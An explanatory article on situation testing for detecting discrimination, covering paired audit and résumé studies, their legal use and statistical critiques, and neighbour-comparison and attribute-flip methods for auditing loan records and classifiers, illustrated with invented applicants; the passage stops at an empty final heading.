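# Situation testing for discrimination detection: flipping a protected attribute and comparing the decisions

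## From paired testers to paired records

Situation testing detects discrimination by comparing the treatment of two people who differ in a protected attribute but are alike in the respects that should matter to the decision. Protected attributes are traits, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Researchers and civil-rights organisations developed the method as a field procedure in housing and employment. Computer scientists later applied it to records of past decisions, such as a bank's loan approvals and refusals, and to the models that institutions train on those records.

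In the field version, an organisation recruits two testers, matches them on age, manner, dress and paper qualifications, and sends both to apply for the same job, flat or service. Economists call this an audit study. Suppose a landlord shows a flat to the white tester but tells the Black tester that it is already taken. This is only weak evidence of discrimination, because the landlord may really have let the flat between the two visits. Researchers therefore repeat the test many times and count how often the tester from each group is treated better.

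### Résumé studies

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes three problems with live testers before proposing an alternative. Even several days of training cannot remove every difference between two testers. Testers also know the purpose of the study and may behave in interviews in ways that produce the result they expect. And because testers are expensive, most studies use only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can largely determine the finding.

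They sent résumés instead of testers. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four invented résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively white name to one résumé and a distinctively African-American name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those that people in a street survey did not link to the expected race.

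Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white names drew a callback 9.65 percent of the time and those with African-American names 6.45 percent. Eight more years of work experience would have raised the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge the study's limits, which are that a callback is not a job, a name only suggests a race, and many people find work through acquaintances rather than through advertisements.

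Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment to find out which employers discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job, in four pairs of one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones. That gap is proportionally far smaller than the one in Boston and Chicago, and it varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected no more than about one of them to be a false alarm. Identifying individual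 companies this way took roughly a thousand applications to each.

### Testers in court

The U.S. Supreme Court considered paired testing as early as 1982, in *Havens Realty Corporation v. Coleman*. The case arose from a test by one Black and one white tester, both working for a fair-housing group, at an apartment complex outside Richmond, Virginia. As Barth (1982) summarised it in *Civil Rights*, the Court held that testers who receive false information about available housing have standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Testers have since sued under several other anti-discrimination statutes. Cole (2022) argues in *A Standoff* that this line of cases is now in tension with *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that reframed the rules on standing.

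The legal position is less clear for employment. Two of the main papers in the field cite the same 1996 document from the federal employment regulator but describe the position differently. Neumark writes in his 2012 article on audit studies, discussed below, that American courts allow testing organisations to file claims on the evidence they collect, whereas Kline and colleagues call the legal standing of such organisations unresolved. Kline and colleagues also doubt that the statistics from a résumé study would win a case alone, and expect them to be more useful for choosing whom to investigate.

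In the European Union, situation testing matters because of the burden of proof. A claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was none. Ringelheim (2019) treats situation testing and statistics as ways to establish those facts, using Belgium, France and Ireland as examples. A 2003 Belgian statute, since repealed, named situation tests as facts that could shift the burden. Neven, Ringelheim and van der Plancke (2022) cover the use of tests in Belgian civil and criminal proceedings, as well as tests carried out by labour inspectors. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* discusses testers among the circumstances that are irrelevant to a finding of discrimination, which suggests that a claim need not fail because the tester never wanted the flat.

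### What pairing assumes

A paired test assumes that the two applicants are equal in everything the decision-maker cares about, apart from the protected attribute. The researcher can equalise what is on the résumé, but employers also care about traits it doesn't show, such as reliability, and may have beliefs about how those traits vary within each group.

Heckman (1998) showed in *Detecting Discrimination* that characteristics the researcher does not control can spoil the test even when their average is the same in both groups. Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose productivity, X₁ + X₂, reaches a threshold c. The résumé shows X₁, which the researcher sets to the same level for everyone, but the researcher does not control X₂. If X₂ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a callback is Φ((X₁ − c)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve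 lying below z. The threshold is the same for both groups, so there is no discrimination in the ordinary sense, but σ may differ between the groups, and then their callback rates can differ too.

Suppose c is 0 and σ is 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. If the researcher writes weak résumés, with X₁ at −1, the formula gives callback rates of 25 percent for white applicants and 16 percent for Black applicants. A weak applicant needs an unusually high X₂ to get a callback, and such values are more common among white applicants because their X₂ varies more. With strong résumés, at X₁ = +1, the rates are 75 and 84 percent, so the employer appears to discriminate against white applicants instead. In Heckman's account, an audit can therefore find discrimination where none exists, and it can also miss real discrimination.

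Heckman also thought the audit evidence of the time was thin even at face value. In the audits he tabulated, employers treated both testers alike in about 86 percent of cases in Chicago and 75 percent in Washington. This point is weaker than the one about variance, because in most of those cases neither tester got the job, which is what happens to most applications. When Washington employers chose only one tester, they chose the white tester 46 times and the Black tester 14 times. Denver employers slightly favored the Black tester, 12 to 7.

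*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) responds to the variance objection using the formula above. When σ is large, a given improvement in the résumé changes the callback rate less. So if a study includes both better and worse résumés, the researcher can compare how strongly quality affects callbacks in each group, work out the ratio of the two σ's, and separate the effect of race from the effect of unequal variance. This method assumes that a given qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups, which can be partly tested if the data include several qualifications.

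Bertrand and Mullainathan's data happened to suit this correction. Better résumés had raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white applicants but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black applicants, which would fit a larger σ for Black applicants. Neumark estimated that σ was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants as for white applicants, depending on the specification, though none of these ratios differed significantly from 1. The correction raised the estimated effect of race on how employers valued an applicant from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, but it also made the estimate much less precise, raising the standard error from less than 1 point to around 4.

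The correction does not always give that result. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten studies with suitable data. The findings on rental housing held up. In the labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

How much this weakens a résumé study depends on the study's purpose. An employer who calls Greg but not Jamal about the same résumé has responded to the name, even if a belief about variance motivated the choice. Kline and colleagues count any such response as disparate treatment, the American term for treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Neumark is concerned with how far the result generalises. A gap that arises only because the researcher wrote all the résumés at one level of qualification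 may not exist among real applicants, whose qualifications vary widely.

### Records in place of testers

Paired testing cannot be carried out on a file of past decisions. A loan officer who refused an application six years ago cannot receive it again with the applicant's sex changed. The file contains half of each pair, and the analyst has to supply the other half. The analyst can search the file for similar real people of the other group, or train a model on the past decisions, called a proxy classifier, to stand in for the person who made them. If software made the decisions and is still running, the analyst can submit the altered application to it directly.

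All but the last of these lack random assignment. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names at random, so apart from the names, their two groups of résumés differed only by chance. Sex and race are not randomly assigned in a loan file, and the women in it may differ from the men in income, occupation and much else. The loan officer may also have seen things that were never recorded in the file. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran an experiment because survey data have this same weakness, in that employers know more about the applicants than researchers do. Heckman's problem of uncontrolled characteristics is therefore worse here than in a résumé study, where the employer sees only the résumé, which the researcher also has.

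### Terms and measures

The eight invented loan applicants below are enough to define the vocabulary. Income and savings are in thousands.

| Applicant | Sex | Income | Savings | Recorded decision | Classifier's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | woman | 52 | 15 | granted | granted |
| B | woman | 38 | 9 | granted | refused |
| C | woman | 40 | 10 | refused | granted |
| D | woman | 25 | 3 | refused | refused |
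| E | man | 55 | 16 | granted | granted |
| F | man | 40 | 10 | granted | granted |
| G | man | 39 | 9 | granted | granted |
| H | man | 24 | 3 | refused | refused |

Sex is the protected attribute, and a granted loan is the favourable decision. The bank's recorded decision is called the label. A classifier is a model trained on such records to predict the label from the other columns. This one simply grants the loan if income is at least 39.

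Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of the protected attribute. The bank refused applicant C, a woman, and accepted applicant F, a man, although they have the same income and savings, so C is the kind of record that situation testing is meant to find. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A minimum income requirement could do this wherever women earn less. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) focus on indirect discrimination, partly because many automated systems may not use the protected attribute as an input. A seemingly neutral attribute such as postcode can still act as a proxy for the protected attribute if the two are correlated.

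Many of the classifiers in this literature are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of a favourable decision, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Even chances give log-odds of 0, and a probability of 80 percent gives odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39. If being a woman carries a weight of −0.4, it lowers the log-odds by 0.4 for every applicant, but the probability falls by different amounts, from 50 to about 40 percent for a borderline applicant and from 95 to about 93 percent for a strong one. With the cut-off, or decision boundary, at the usual 50 percent, only the borderline applicant might get a different decision.

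Individual fairness means that similar people get similar decisions. Group fairness compares rates between whole groups, and a set of decisions can satisfy one without satisfying the other. In the experiment on large employers, men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Research on correcting data often uses four group measures. The values here are for the classifier in the table, with men as the comparison group.

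- Statistical parity difference is the rate of favourable predictions among women minus the rate among men: 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25. Zero means equal rates.
- Disparate impact is the same comparison as a ratio: 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. A rule of thumb in American employment regulation treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
- Equal opportunity difference looks only at people whose recorded decision was favourable and compares how often the classifier agrees. It does so for one woman of two and three men of three, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
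- Average odds difference takes the mean of that figure and the corresponding gap among people with an unfavourable recorded decision. There the classifier grants a loan to one woman of two and to no man, a gap of +0.5, so the mean is 0.

The zero in the last line comes from two gaps of opposite sign cancelling out. Another problem is that the last two measures treat the recorded decision as correct. The bank refused C the loan that the classifier grants her, so both the +0.5 and the zero depend on counting that grant as a mistake, even if the bank's refusal was discriminatory and therefore the actual mistake.

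Most experiments on these methods use the same few public datasets. German credit describes 1,000 bank customers and labels each a good or bad credit risk. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and includes each defendant's scores from a commercial risk-assessment tool and whether they were charged with a new offence within two years. Adult, an extract from the 1994 United States census, records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Adult's label describes a person's income rather than a decision about them, so there is no loan officer or employer whose biased judgement could explain a suspicious label.

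## Comparing a record with similar real people

An analyst can look for the missing half of a pair among the existing records. If a bank refused a woman a loan, the analyst can compare how it treated men in a similar financial position with how it treated other women in that position. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) turned this idea into an algorithm in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*. The "k-NN" in the title stands for k-nearest-neighbour classification, a standard technique that predicts a record's label from the labels of the k records most similar to it.

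### The procedure

With sex as the protected attribute and loans as the decision, the neighbour comparison runs as follows.

1. The analyst chooses the attributes that a lender may lawfully consider, such as income and credit history. Sex is not one of them.
2. The analyst defines a distance between any two applicants by adding up their differences on these attributes. For a number, the difference is the gap on a standardised scale. For a category, it is 0 if the two applicants match and 1 if they don't.
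3. For each woman r whom the bank refused, the analyst finds the k nearest other women and the k nearest men.
4. The analyst computes p₁, the share of those women whom the bank refused, and p₂, the share of those men whom it refused. The score is diff(r) = p₁ − p₂.
5. If diff(r) is at least a chosen threshold t, the analyst flags r as a possible victim of discrimination.

Women who got the loan receive no flag, because they have no refusal to complain about.

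Suppose k is 8 and t is 0.1, and the bank refused six of the eight women nearest to r but only two of the eight nearest men. Then p₁ is 0.75, p₂ is 0.25 and diff(r) is 0.5, well above the threshold. With so few neighbours, though, each decision changes the score by 0.125, so one more refusal among the women than among the men would be enough to flag r.

Luong and colleagues therefore added a correction for chance. It puts a confidence interval around the score:

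diff(r) ± z · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)/k )

Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The analyst flags r only if the lower end of the interval is at least t. In the example, the margin is 0.42, so the interval starts at 0.08 and the analyst does not flag r, even though the bank refused similar women three times as often as similar men. With k at 32 and the same refusal rates, the margin shrinks to 0.21, the interval starts at 0.29, and the analyst flags r.

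The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. A common rule of thumb requires at least five refusals and five acceptances on each side, which is impossible with eight neighbours. A larger k solves this problem but includes people who resemble r less. The correction does not account for the number of tests either. Even if the bank treated everyone alike, about 2.5 percent of the 95 percent intervals would lie wholly above zero, giving about 25 false alarms per 1,000 refused women at a threshold near zero.

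### What the flagged records have in common

A list of flagged individuals doesn't show whether they have anything in common. To find out, Luong and colleagues trained a second classifier on the results, with "flagged" or "not flagged" as the label. If this classifier is a decision tree, which sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions, each path through the tree describes a type of applicant. One path might describe women with little savings who wanted a large car loan, most of whom were flagged. An investigator could then check how the bank handles car loans. Because the tree is trained on the flags, if the neighbour comparison was wrong about these women, the tree will be wrong about them too.

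### When the neighbours are not comparable

The comparison depends on the neighbours being similar in the right respects, and this can fail even when the arithmetic is correct.

The simplest failure occurs when the data contain nobody similar. The method still picks the k nearest men, however different they are. *From Laws to Algorithms* (Iritie and Lenders, 2024) gives an example from COMPAS, the dataset of Florida defendants. One Black defendant was 45 years old with 38 prior offences, and the most similar white defendant was 56 with 17. A difference in their risk scores would be weak evidence that race affected the scores, yet the basic method would count the white defendant as a neighbour.

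The comparison may also leave out a relevant attribute. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives an invented example in which an employer hires five of 12 women and five of 12 men, and so seems to treat them equally. But eight of the women and only four of the men applied for jobs with flexible hours, which were harder to get. The employer hired a quarter of the applicants of each sex for those jobs, and three of four women and four of eight men for the other jobs. An analyst who leaves out the type of job will miss that men were less likely than women to be hired for the other jobs.

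Leaving out an attribute can also create a false alarm. *Anti-discrimination learning* (Zhang and Wu, 2017) cites graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall. Within departments, the data showed a slight bias in favour of women, but women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people. If the file did not record the department, a neighbour comparison could wrongly flag many women who were rejected because they had applied to a more selective department.

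Statisticians often handle such differences with a propensity score, here the estimated probability that a person belongs to the protected group given their other attributes. The analyst then compares people with similar scores. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) applied this approach to real datasets and found that the adjustment could raise or lower the estimated effect of group membership. Zhang and Wu object that the adjustment can make the bias worse. The adjustment works only if the chosen attributes capture every common influence on group membership and the decision, and nobody can verify this without knowing how the attributes affect one another. A neighbour comparison has the same weakness because it cannot match people on attributes missing from the data.

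The opposite mistake is to match people on an attribute that should not count. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the example of a postcode in a loan file. It may indicate financial means, which a lender may consider, but it may also be a proxy for race. Banks once practised redlining, refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods with largely non-white populations. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, points out that redlining could treat residents of the same neighbourhood alike whatever their race and still harm non-white people more. If the analyst treats postcode as a legitimate attribute, the nearest white neighbours of a refused Black applicant will tend to live in the same area and to have been refused too, so diff(r) will be near zero.

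Even with a sound list of attributes, someone must decide how much each should count. In Lenders's example, the bank refused a Black applicant who had defaulted before and wanted to borrow between 20,000 and 30,000. It accepted two white applicants, one who wanted the same amount but had never defaulted and one who had defaulted but wanted less. Leaving the postcode aside, each differs from the Black applicant on one attribute, so both are equally similar to that applicant under Luong and colleagues' distance. A loan officer would probably care far more about the default, so the white applicant who had also defaulted is the better comparison.

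### Choosing attributes with a causal network

In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) use a causal Bayesian network to choose the attributes and set their weights. The network includes a diagram in which an arrow from one attribute to another means that the first directly influences the second. It also includes the probabilities of each attribute's values, given the values of the attributes that point to it. An expert can draw the network, or an algorithm can estimate it from the data.

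Their distance uses only the attributes with an arrow leading directly to the decision, apart from the protected attribute itself. The reason is a property of these networks. If no unmeasured factor influences two attributes at once, then the probability of a decision depends only on its direct causes:

P(decision | all other attributes) = P(decision | its direct causes)

If two applicants match on the direct causes of the decision, no other difference between them can affect it. The distance therefore excludes postcode if postcode depends on race but has no arrow to the decision.

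The network also supplies the weights. To compare applicants r and s on one attribute, the analyst gives r the value that s has, keeps r's other values fixed, and calculates how much the probability of a favourable decision changes. This change multiplies the ordinary difference between the two values, and the distance is the sum over all direct causes:

d(r, s) = Σᵢ | effectᵢ(r, s) × differenceᵢ(r, s) |

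Suppose that, in Lenders's example, removing the default would raise the Black applicant's chance of a loan from 30 to 70 percent, while asking for the smaller amount would raise it only to 35 percent. The white applicant with no default is then at a distance of 0.40, and the white applicant who had also defaulted but wanted a smaller loan is at 0.05. The second applicant, who got the loan, is now the nearer neighbour.

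After finding the neighbours, Zhang and colleagues compare refusal rates as before. They reported good accuracy and efficiency on a real dataset. Lenders stresses a practical difficulty: experts often cannot supply the network, and algorithms that estimate one can give unstable results. The search for neighbours ignores any attribute without an arrow to the decision, so one missing arrow can change who the neighbours are.

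### Learning the weights from past decisions

Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, wanted a distance that needed neither a network nor an expert. Their method starts from the weighted Euclidean distance between two applicants x and y:

d(x, y) = √( Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Each attribute i has a weight wᵢ, and an algorithm chooses the weights to place people with the same recorded decision close together and people with different decisions far apart. For women and men separately, it takes the average squared distance between pairs with the same decision and subtracts the average for pairs with different decisions. It then minimizes the sum of these two results plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

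The squared distance is a sum over attributes, so we can compute the best weight for each attribute separately. Let gᵢ be the average squared difference on attribute i among pairs with different decisions, minus the average among pairs with the same decision, summed over the two sexes. The best weight is gᵢ/(2λ) if gᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. An attribute therefore gets a large weight if it separates accepted from refused applicants of the same sex.

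Splitting the applicants by sex removes some proxy attributes. Suppose a bank favours men and ignores height. Accepted applicants will be taller on average, because more of them are men, and an algorithm that pooled everyone would give height a positive weight. Within each sex, however, accepted and refused applicants are equally tall on average, so height gets a weight of zero. Lenders and Calders proved this for any attribute that is unrelated to the decision once the protected attribute is known.

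The proof does not cover redlining in the original sense. If a bank refuses everyone in certain neighbourhoods, including white residents, then postcode separates accepted from refused applicants of the same race and gets a positive weight. A causal network would also have an arrow from postcode to the decision. Both methods can discard an attribute that is merely correlated with the protected one, but if the bank based its decisions on that attribute, someone still has to decide whether the bank was entitled to use it.

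#### Comparing with men only

Lenders and Calders also dropped the nearest women from the score, so it becomes the share of the k nearest men who got the loan. They argue that a paired test compares a woman's treatment with that of similar men, so the treatment of other women is irrelevant.

The two scores differ for applicant C from the earlier table. She has an income of 40 and savings of 10, and the bank refused her. With k = 2, her nearest men are F and G and her nearest women are B and A, and the bank accepted all four. Luong and colleagues' score is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, and C gets no flag. Lenders and Calders' score is 1, the highest possible.

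This approach risks false alarms. If an employer makes offers at random to 80 percent of equally capable men and women, each rejected woman will score about 0.8, although nobody discriminated against her. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) has a measure with a similar problem. It subtracts the share of favourable outcomes among matched people outside the protected group from the person's own outcome, which is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. Any negative result counts as discrimination, so a rejected woman is counted as a victim even if only one matched man succeeded.

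Lenders and Calders tried to limit false alarms through their choice of the threshold t. They computed the same score for refused men, assuming that nobody had discriminated against them, and set t at the top of the normal range of those scores, which is the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. They also used men's records to choose k, testing whether 10, 20, 30 or 40 neighbours best predicted the recorded decisions for men from those for other men.

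#### Results

Nobody knows which decisions in a real dataset were discriminatory, so Lenders reports tests on simulated employees. Skill and working hours determined whether a person's wage was high or low. The simulation then changed some women's wages from high to low, but not those of women with high skill or long hours. It also added one, four or seven attributes that differed between the sexes but had no effect on wages. The methods had to recover the women's original wages. The learned distance did better than the earlier ones, especially when there were several irrelevant attributes, which Luong and colleagues' distance gave as much weight as skill.

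In a second version, women also tended to work fewer hours, so the biased decision-maker caused only part of the wage gap. The difference in hours made similar men harder to find and the scores less accurate. Some later methods address such differences by choosing men whose records are close to an adjusted version of the woman's record.

On Adult, Lenders could only inspect the neighbours that each method chose. The table shows one person's ten nearest neighbours from the unprivileged group.

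| Attribute | Person | Equal weights | Causal network | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 44 | mean 44.5 | mean 45.9 | mean 45.7 |
| Education | doctorate | 6 of 10 match | 10 of 10 match | 10 of 10 match |
| Weekly hours | 38 | mean 42.6 | mean 55.9 | mean 41.6 |
| Employer | government | 10 of 10 match | 1 of 10 matches | 4 of 10 match |

With equal weights, every neighbour works for the government, but four lack a doctorate, which matters more for income than the type of employer. The estimated network had no arrow from working hours to income, so the neighbours chosen with it work 18 more hours a week than the person they are matched to. The learned weights avoid both problems, although most of the neighbours have a different kind of employer. As the number of attributes grows, neighbours who match on all of them become harder to find.

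Age and being married are among the six attributes with the largest learned weights in the Adult dataset. Zhang and Wu list age and marital status among the attributes that the law may protect. The algorithm can identify attributes associated with high income, but whether a comparison should depend on them is a legal question.

People can also judge similarity directly. Lenders describes a proposal by Wang and colleagues (2019) in which people rate how likely each of 200 individuals should be to receive a favourable decision, and another by Ilvento (2019) that asks people how similar pairs of individuals are. Lenders objects that such ratings take a long time to collect and may be inconsistent or biased.

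### Later distances

Categories cause difficulties of their own, because two job titles are not a measurable distance apart. Famiani, Peiretti and Pensa (2024), in *Interpretable Fair Distance Learning for Categorical Data*, infer the distance between two values from how each occurs together with the values of other attributes. Two job titles are close if the people who hold them have similar levels of experience, for instance. To choose which other attributes to use, their method gives attribute X the following score as a guide to attribute Y:

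(1 − α) · SU(X, Y) + α · (1 − SU(X, S))

S is the protected attribute, and SU (symmetric uncertainty) measures how much two attributes reveal about each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the method considers only X's usefulness. As α rises towards 1, it increasingly avoids attributes that reveal S.

In a small hiring example from Famiani and colleagues, a man and a woman both apply to be a cybersecurity analyst, with medium experience and full-time hours, and the employer hires only the man. The original distance counts gender, so it places the man closer to another man, who applied to be a data scientist, than to the woman. The corrected distance pairs him with the woman. Famiani and colleagues report that their distances also led to less discriminatory classifiers, including when compared with a recent method for removing correlations with the protected attribute.

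Correlation with the protected attribute is a rough guide to which attributes are improper, though. In the same example, part-time work, the proxy that the method should play down, has a symmetric uncertainty of 0.094 with gender. The value for job position, which an employer is allowed to consider, is nearly as high at 0.087.

Iritie and Lenders returned to the problem of neighbours who are too far away. They use everyone within a maximum distance m instead of a fixed number of neighbours k. To set m, they calculate each person's distance to their nearest neighbour, then take the upper quartile of those distances plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. They also bring the protected group's neighbours back into the score, test each score for significance, and examine members of the other group who may have been favoured.

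One test of the method used COMPAS data and treated a medium or high risk score as the unfavourable decision. Among Black defendants with such a score and white defendants with a low one, about 17 percent had no near neighbour, 44 percent had too few cases for a significance test, and 27 percent had a result that was not significant. Only the remaining 12 percent or so received a score from the method. The method identified 221 Black defendants as treated unfairly. The 2021 rule identified none, because its threshold was 1.12 and the share it is compared with cannot exceed 1. The threshold was that high because so many white defendants with an unfavourable risk score had neighbours with favourable ones.

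There are two reasons to doubt the figure of 221. First, when the groups are too small for the ordinary two-group test, Iritie and Lenders use a one-group test that ignores the uncertainty in the second group's rate. They apply it only if the score times the number of neighbours is at least 5, and simple arithmetic shows that every score meeting this condition also passes the test. Second, the method partly matched people on events that came after the risk assessment. The two attributes with the largest weights are the columns *is_recid* and *r_charge_degree*, which Iritie and Lenders describe as the defendant's offence history. In the public COMPAS file, these columns record whether the person was charged with a new offence after the assessment and how serious that offence was, so the risk score could not have taken them into account.

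### Real decisions about real people

Despite these difficulties, a neighbour comparison has an advantage over a flip test, in which the analyst changes only the protected attribute in a record and checks whether a model's prediction changes. The neighbour comparison uses the bank's actual decisions about real applicants, so it does not need a model to predict what the loan officer would have done, or applicants with invented combinations of attributes.

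Luong and colleagues' version also flags only women whom the bank refused, because they are the people with a possible complaint. Flipping the applicant's sex, by contrast, can also change the prediction for a man or for a woman who got her loan. Luong and colleagues corrected the flagged decisions before training a new classifier, but a flag can also prompt a closer look. Lenders recommends this second use, with a human auditor deciding whether the neighbours are similar enough to support a judgement. In C's case, the auditor could pull the file of F, the man with the same income and savings, and ask the bank why it lent to him and not to her.

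## Flipping the attribute and asking a proxy classifier

Applicant C had a close match in F, but a file of past decisions may contain nobody of the other sex who resembles a given applicant. A flip test instead compares the applicant with a copy of their own record in which only the sex is changed. The copy has no recorded decision because no such person applied, so the analyst uses a proxy classifier's prediction.

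A flip test compares two predictions from the classifier, one for each value of the protected attribute. Comparing the flipped prediction with the bank's decision on the real applicant can show a difference that the flip did not cause. For example, the classifier in the earlier table uses only income and would grant a loan both to C and to a male copy of her. The bank refused C, so the copy's result would differ from the bank's decision even though changing her sex had no effect on the prediction.

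Researchers at North Carolina State University published three versions of this comparison between 2020 and 2022, as parts of methods called Fairway, Fair-SMOTE and Fair-SSL. All three methods are meant to clean training data before it is used to train a final model. They differ in how many proxy classifiers they use and whether they take the recorded decision into account.

### One model, two predictions

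Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, introduced Fair-SMOTE, which has the simplest version:

1. Train one logistic regression on all the records, with sex among the inputs.
2. Use it to predict the decision for every record.
3. Change the sex in every record, from woman to man or from man to woman, and leave the other attributes as they are.
4. Predict the decision for every changed record with the same model.
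5. Flag each record whose two predictions differ.

Take an invented applicant, J, a woman with an income of 32 and savings of 20 (in thousands), whom the bank refused. Suppose the trained model is

log-odds = −4.5 + 0.125 × income + 0.04 × savings − 0.8 if the applicant is a woman

For J, the log-odds are −4.5 + 4.0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.5, which gives a loan probability of 0.38, so the model predicts a refusal. Changing her sex removes the last term, which raises the log-odds to +0.3 and the probability to 0.57, so the model predicts a loan. Because the two predictions differ, the procedure flags J as a discordant record.

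The flip moves everyone's log-odds by 0.8, so it changes the prediction for women whose log-odds lie between −0.8 and 0 (probabilities between 0.31 and 0.50) and for men whose log-odds lie between 0 and 0.8 (probabilities between 0.50 and 0.69). The number of flags therefore depends on the weight for sex and on how many people are close to the decision boundary. Every flagged person would get a better prediction as a man than as a woman.

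The recorded decision affects the result only through training. If the bank had given J her loan, the procedure would still flag her, as long as the model's weights stayed about the same.

The same calculation can also be used to evaluate a model. *FairMask* (2021) flips the protected attribute of every record in the test data and calls the result the Flip Rate. This tests the model itself, whereas Fair-SMOTE uses a model's predictions as evidence about the recorded decisions. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) therefore places Fair-SMOTE's use of situation testing among methods for testing training data.

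### A model for each group

Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, had earlier obtained the two predictions from two separate models:

1. Split the training records into women and men.
2. Train one logistic regression on the women's records and another on the men's.
3. Use both models to predict the decision for every record, whichever group the person belongs to.
4. Flag each record for which the two predictions differ.

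This procedure leaves every record unchanged. For a woman, the women's model estimates how the bank treats people like her, and the men's model estimates how the bank would have treated her if she were a man. Neither model needs sex as an input, because everyone in its training data is the same sex.

Suppose the two models are

women: log-odds = −5.0 + 0.10 × income + 0.10 × savings

men: log-odds = −4.6 + 0.15 × income + 0.01 × savings

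The women's model gives J log-odds of +0.2 and a probability of 0.55, and the men's model gives +0.4 and 0.60. Both predict a loan, so Fairway does not flag her. The bank seems to have given savings much more weight when the applicant was a woman, and J has a lot of savings. The single model had one savings weight for everybody, so it could not represent this difference and predicted a refusal.

Subtracting the women's equation from the men's gives the estimated effect of being a man:

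difference = 0.4 + 0.05 × income − 0.09 × savings

In Fair-SMOTE's model this effect was 0.8 for everyone. With Fairway's two models it varies by applicant and can be negative. K, a second woman whom the bank refused, has an income of 20 and savings of 40. Fair-SMOTE's single model predicts a refusal whether her record lists her as a woman (−1.2) or as a man (−0.4), so Fair-SMOTE does not flag her. Fairway flags her because the women's model predicts a loan (+1.0) and the men's model predicts a refusal (−1.2), even though these predictions imply that she would have done worse as a man.

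The formula printed in the Fairway paper keeps a record only if the two models produce equal log-odds, which would remove almost everyone, including J. The accompanying text instead describes comparing the predicted decisions, and the modest number of deleted records fits that reading.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the flagged records "ambiguous". In the Fairway paper, they use "situation testing" for a different step, flipping the protected attribute in the remaining records to check whether the deletion worked. Later accounts sometimes merge the two steps. *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques* (Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran, 2025) describes Fairway as finding biased records by altering the protected attribute, but that is how Fair-SMOTE finds them.

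### Adding the recorded decision

Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu (2022), in *Fair-SSL*, kept the two models but added a condition:

1. Split the training records by sex and train a logistic regression on each group.
2. Use both models to predict the decision for every record.
3. Compare the two predictions with the recorded decision.
4. Keep the recorded decision if all three agree. Otherwise discard it and treat the record as having no label.

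The person stays in the data without a label, and Fair-SSL later assigns new labels to some of these people. Both models predict a loan for J, but the bank refused her, so the procedure discards the refusal. If the bank had lent to her, its decision would have matched both predictions and she would have kept her label.

| Applicant | Recorded decision | Fair-SMOTE | Fairway | Fair-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
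| J | refused | flagged | not flagged | label discarded |
| J, if the bank had lent | granted | flagged | not flagged | label kept |
| K | refused | not flagged | flagged | label discarded |

With the same two models, Fair-SSL's rule flags every record that Fairway flags, because two conflicting predictions cannot both match the recorded decision. It also flags every record where both predictions differ from the recorded decision, whatever the reason. For example, if the bank refused a man a loan because of a missing document that the file does not mention, his record would lose its label if both models predicted a loan.

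This makes the rule much stricter. It keeps a label only if the model for the person's own group predicts that label correctly, so the share of labels it discards is at least that model's error rate. In the Fair-SMOTE experiments, an ordinary logistic regression was right about 83 percent of the time on Adult, 64 percent on COMPAS and 76 percent on German credit. If Fair-SSL's group models were about as accurate, the rule would discard at least 17, 36 and 24 percent of the labels. Yet Chakraborty and colleagues introduce the rule by citing earlier findings that roughly 10 percent of the labels in such datasets are unfair.

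### How many records each procedure flags

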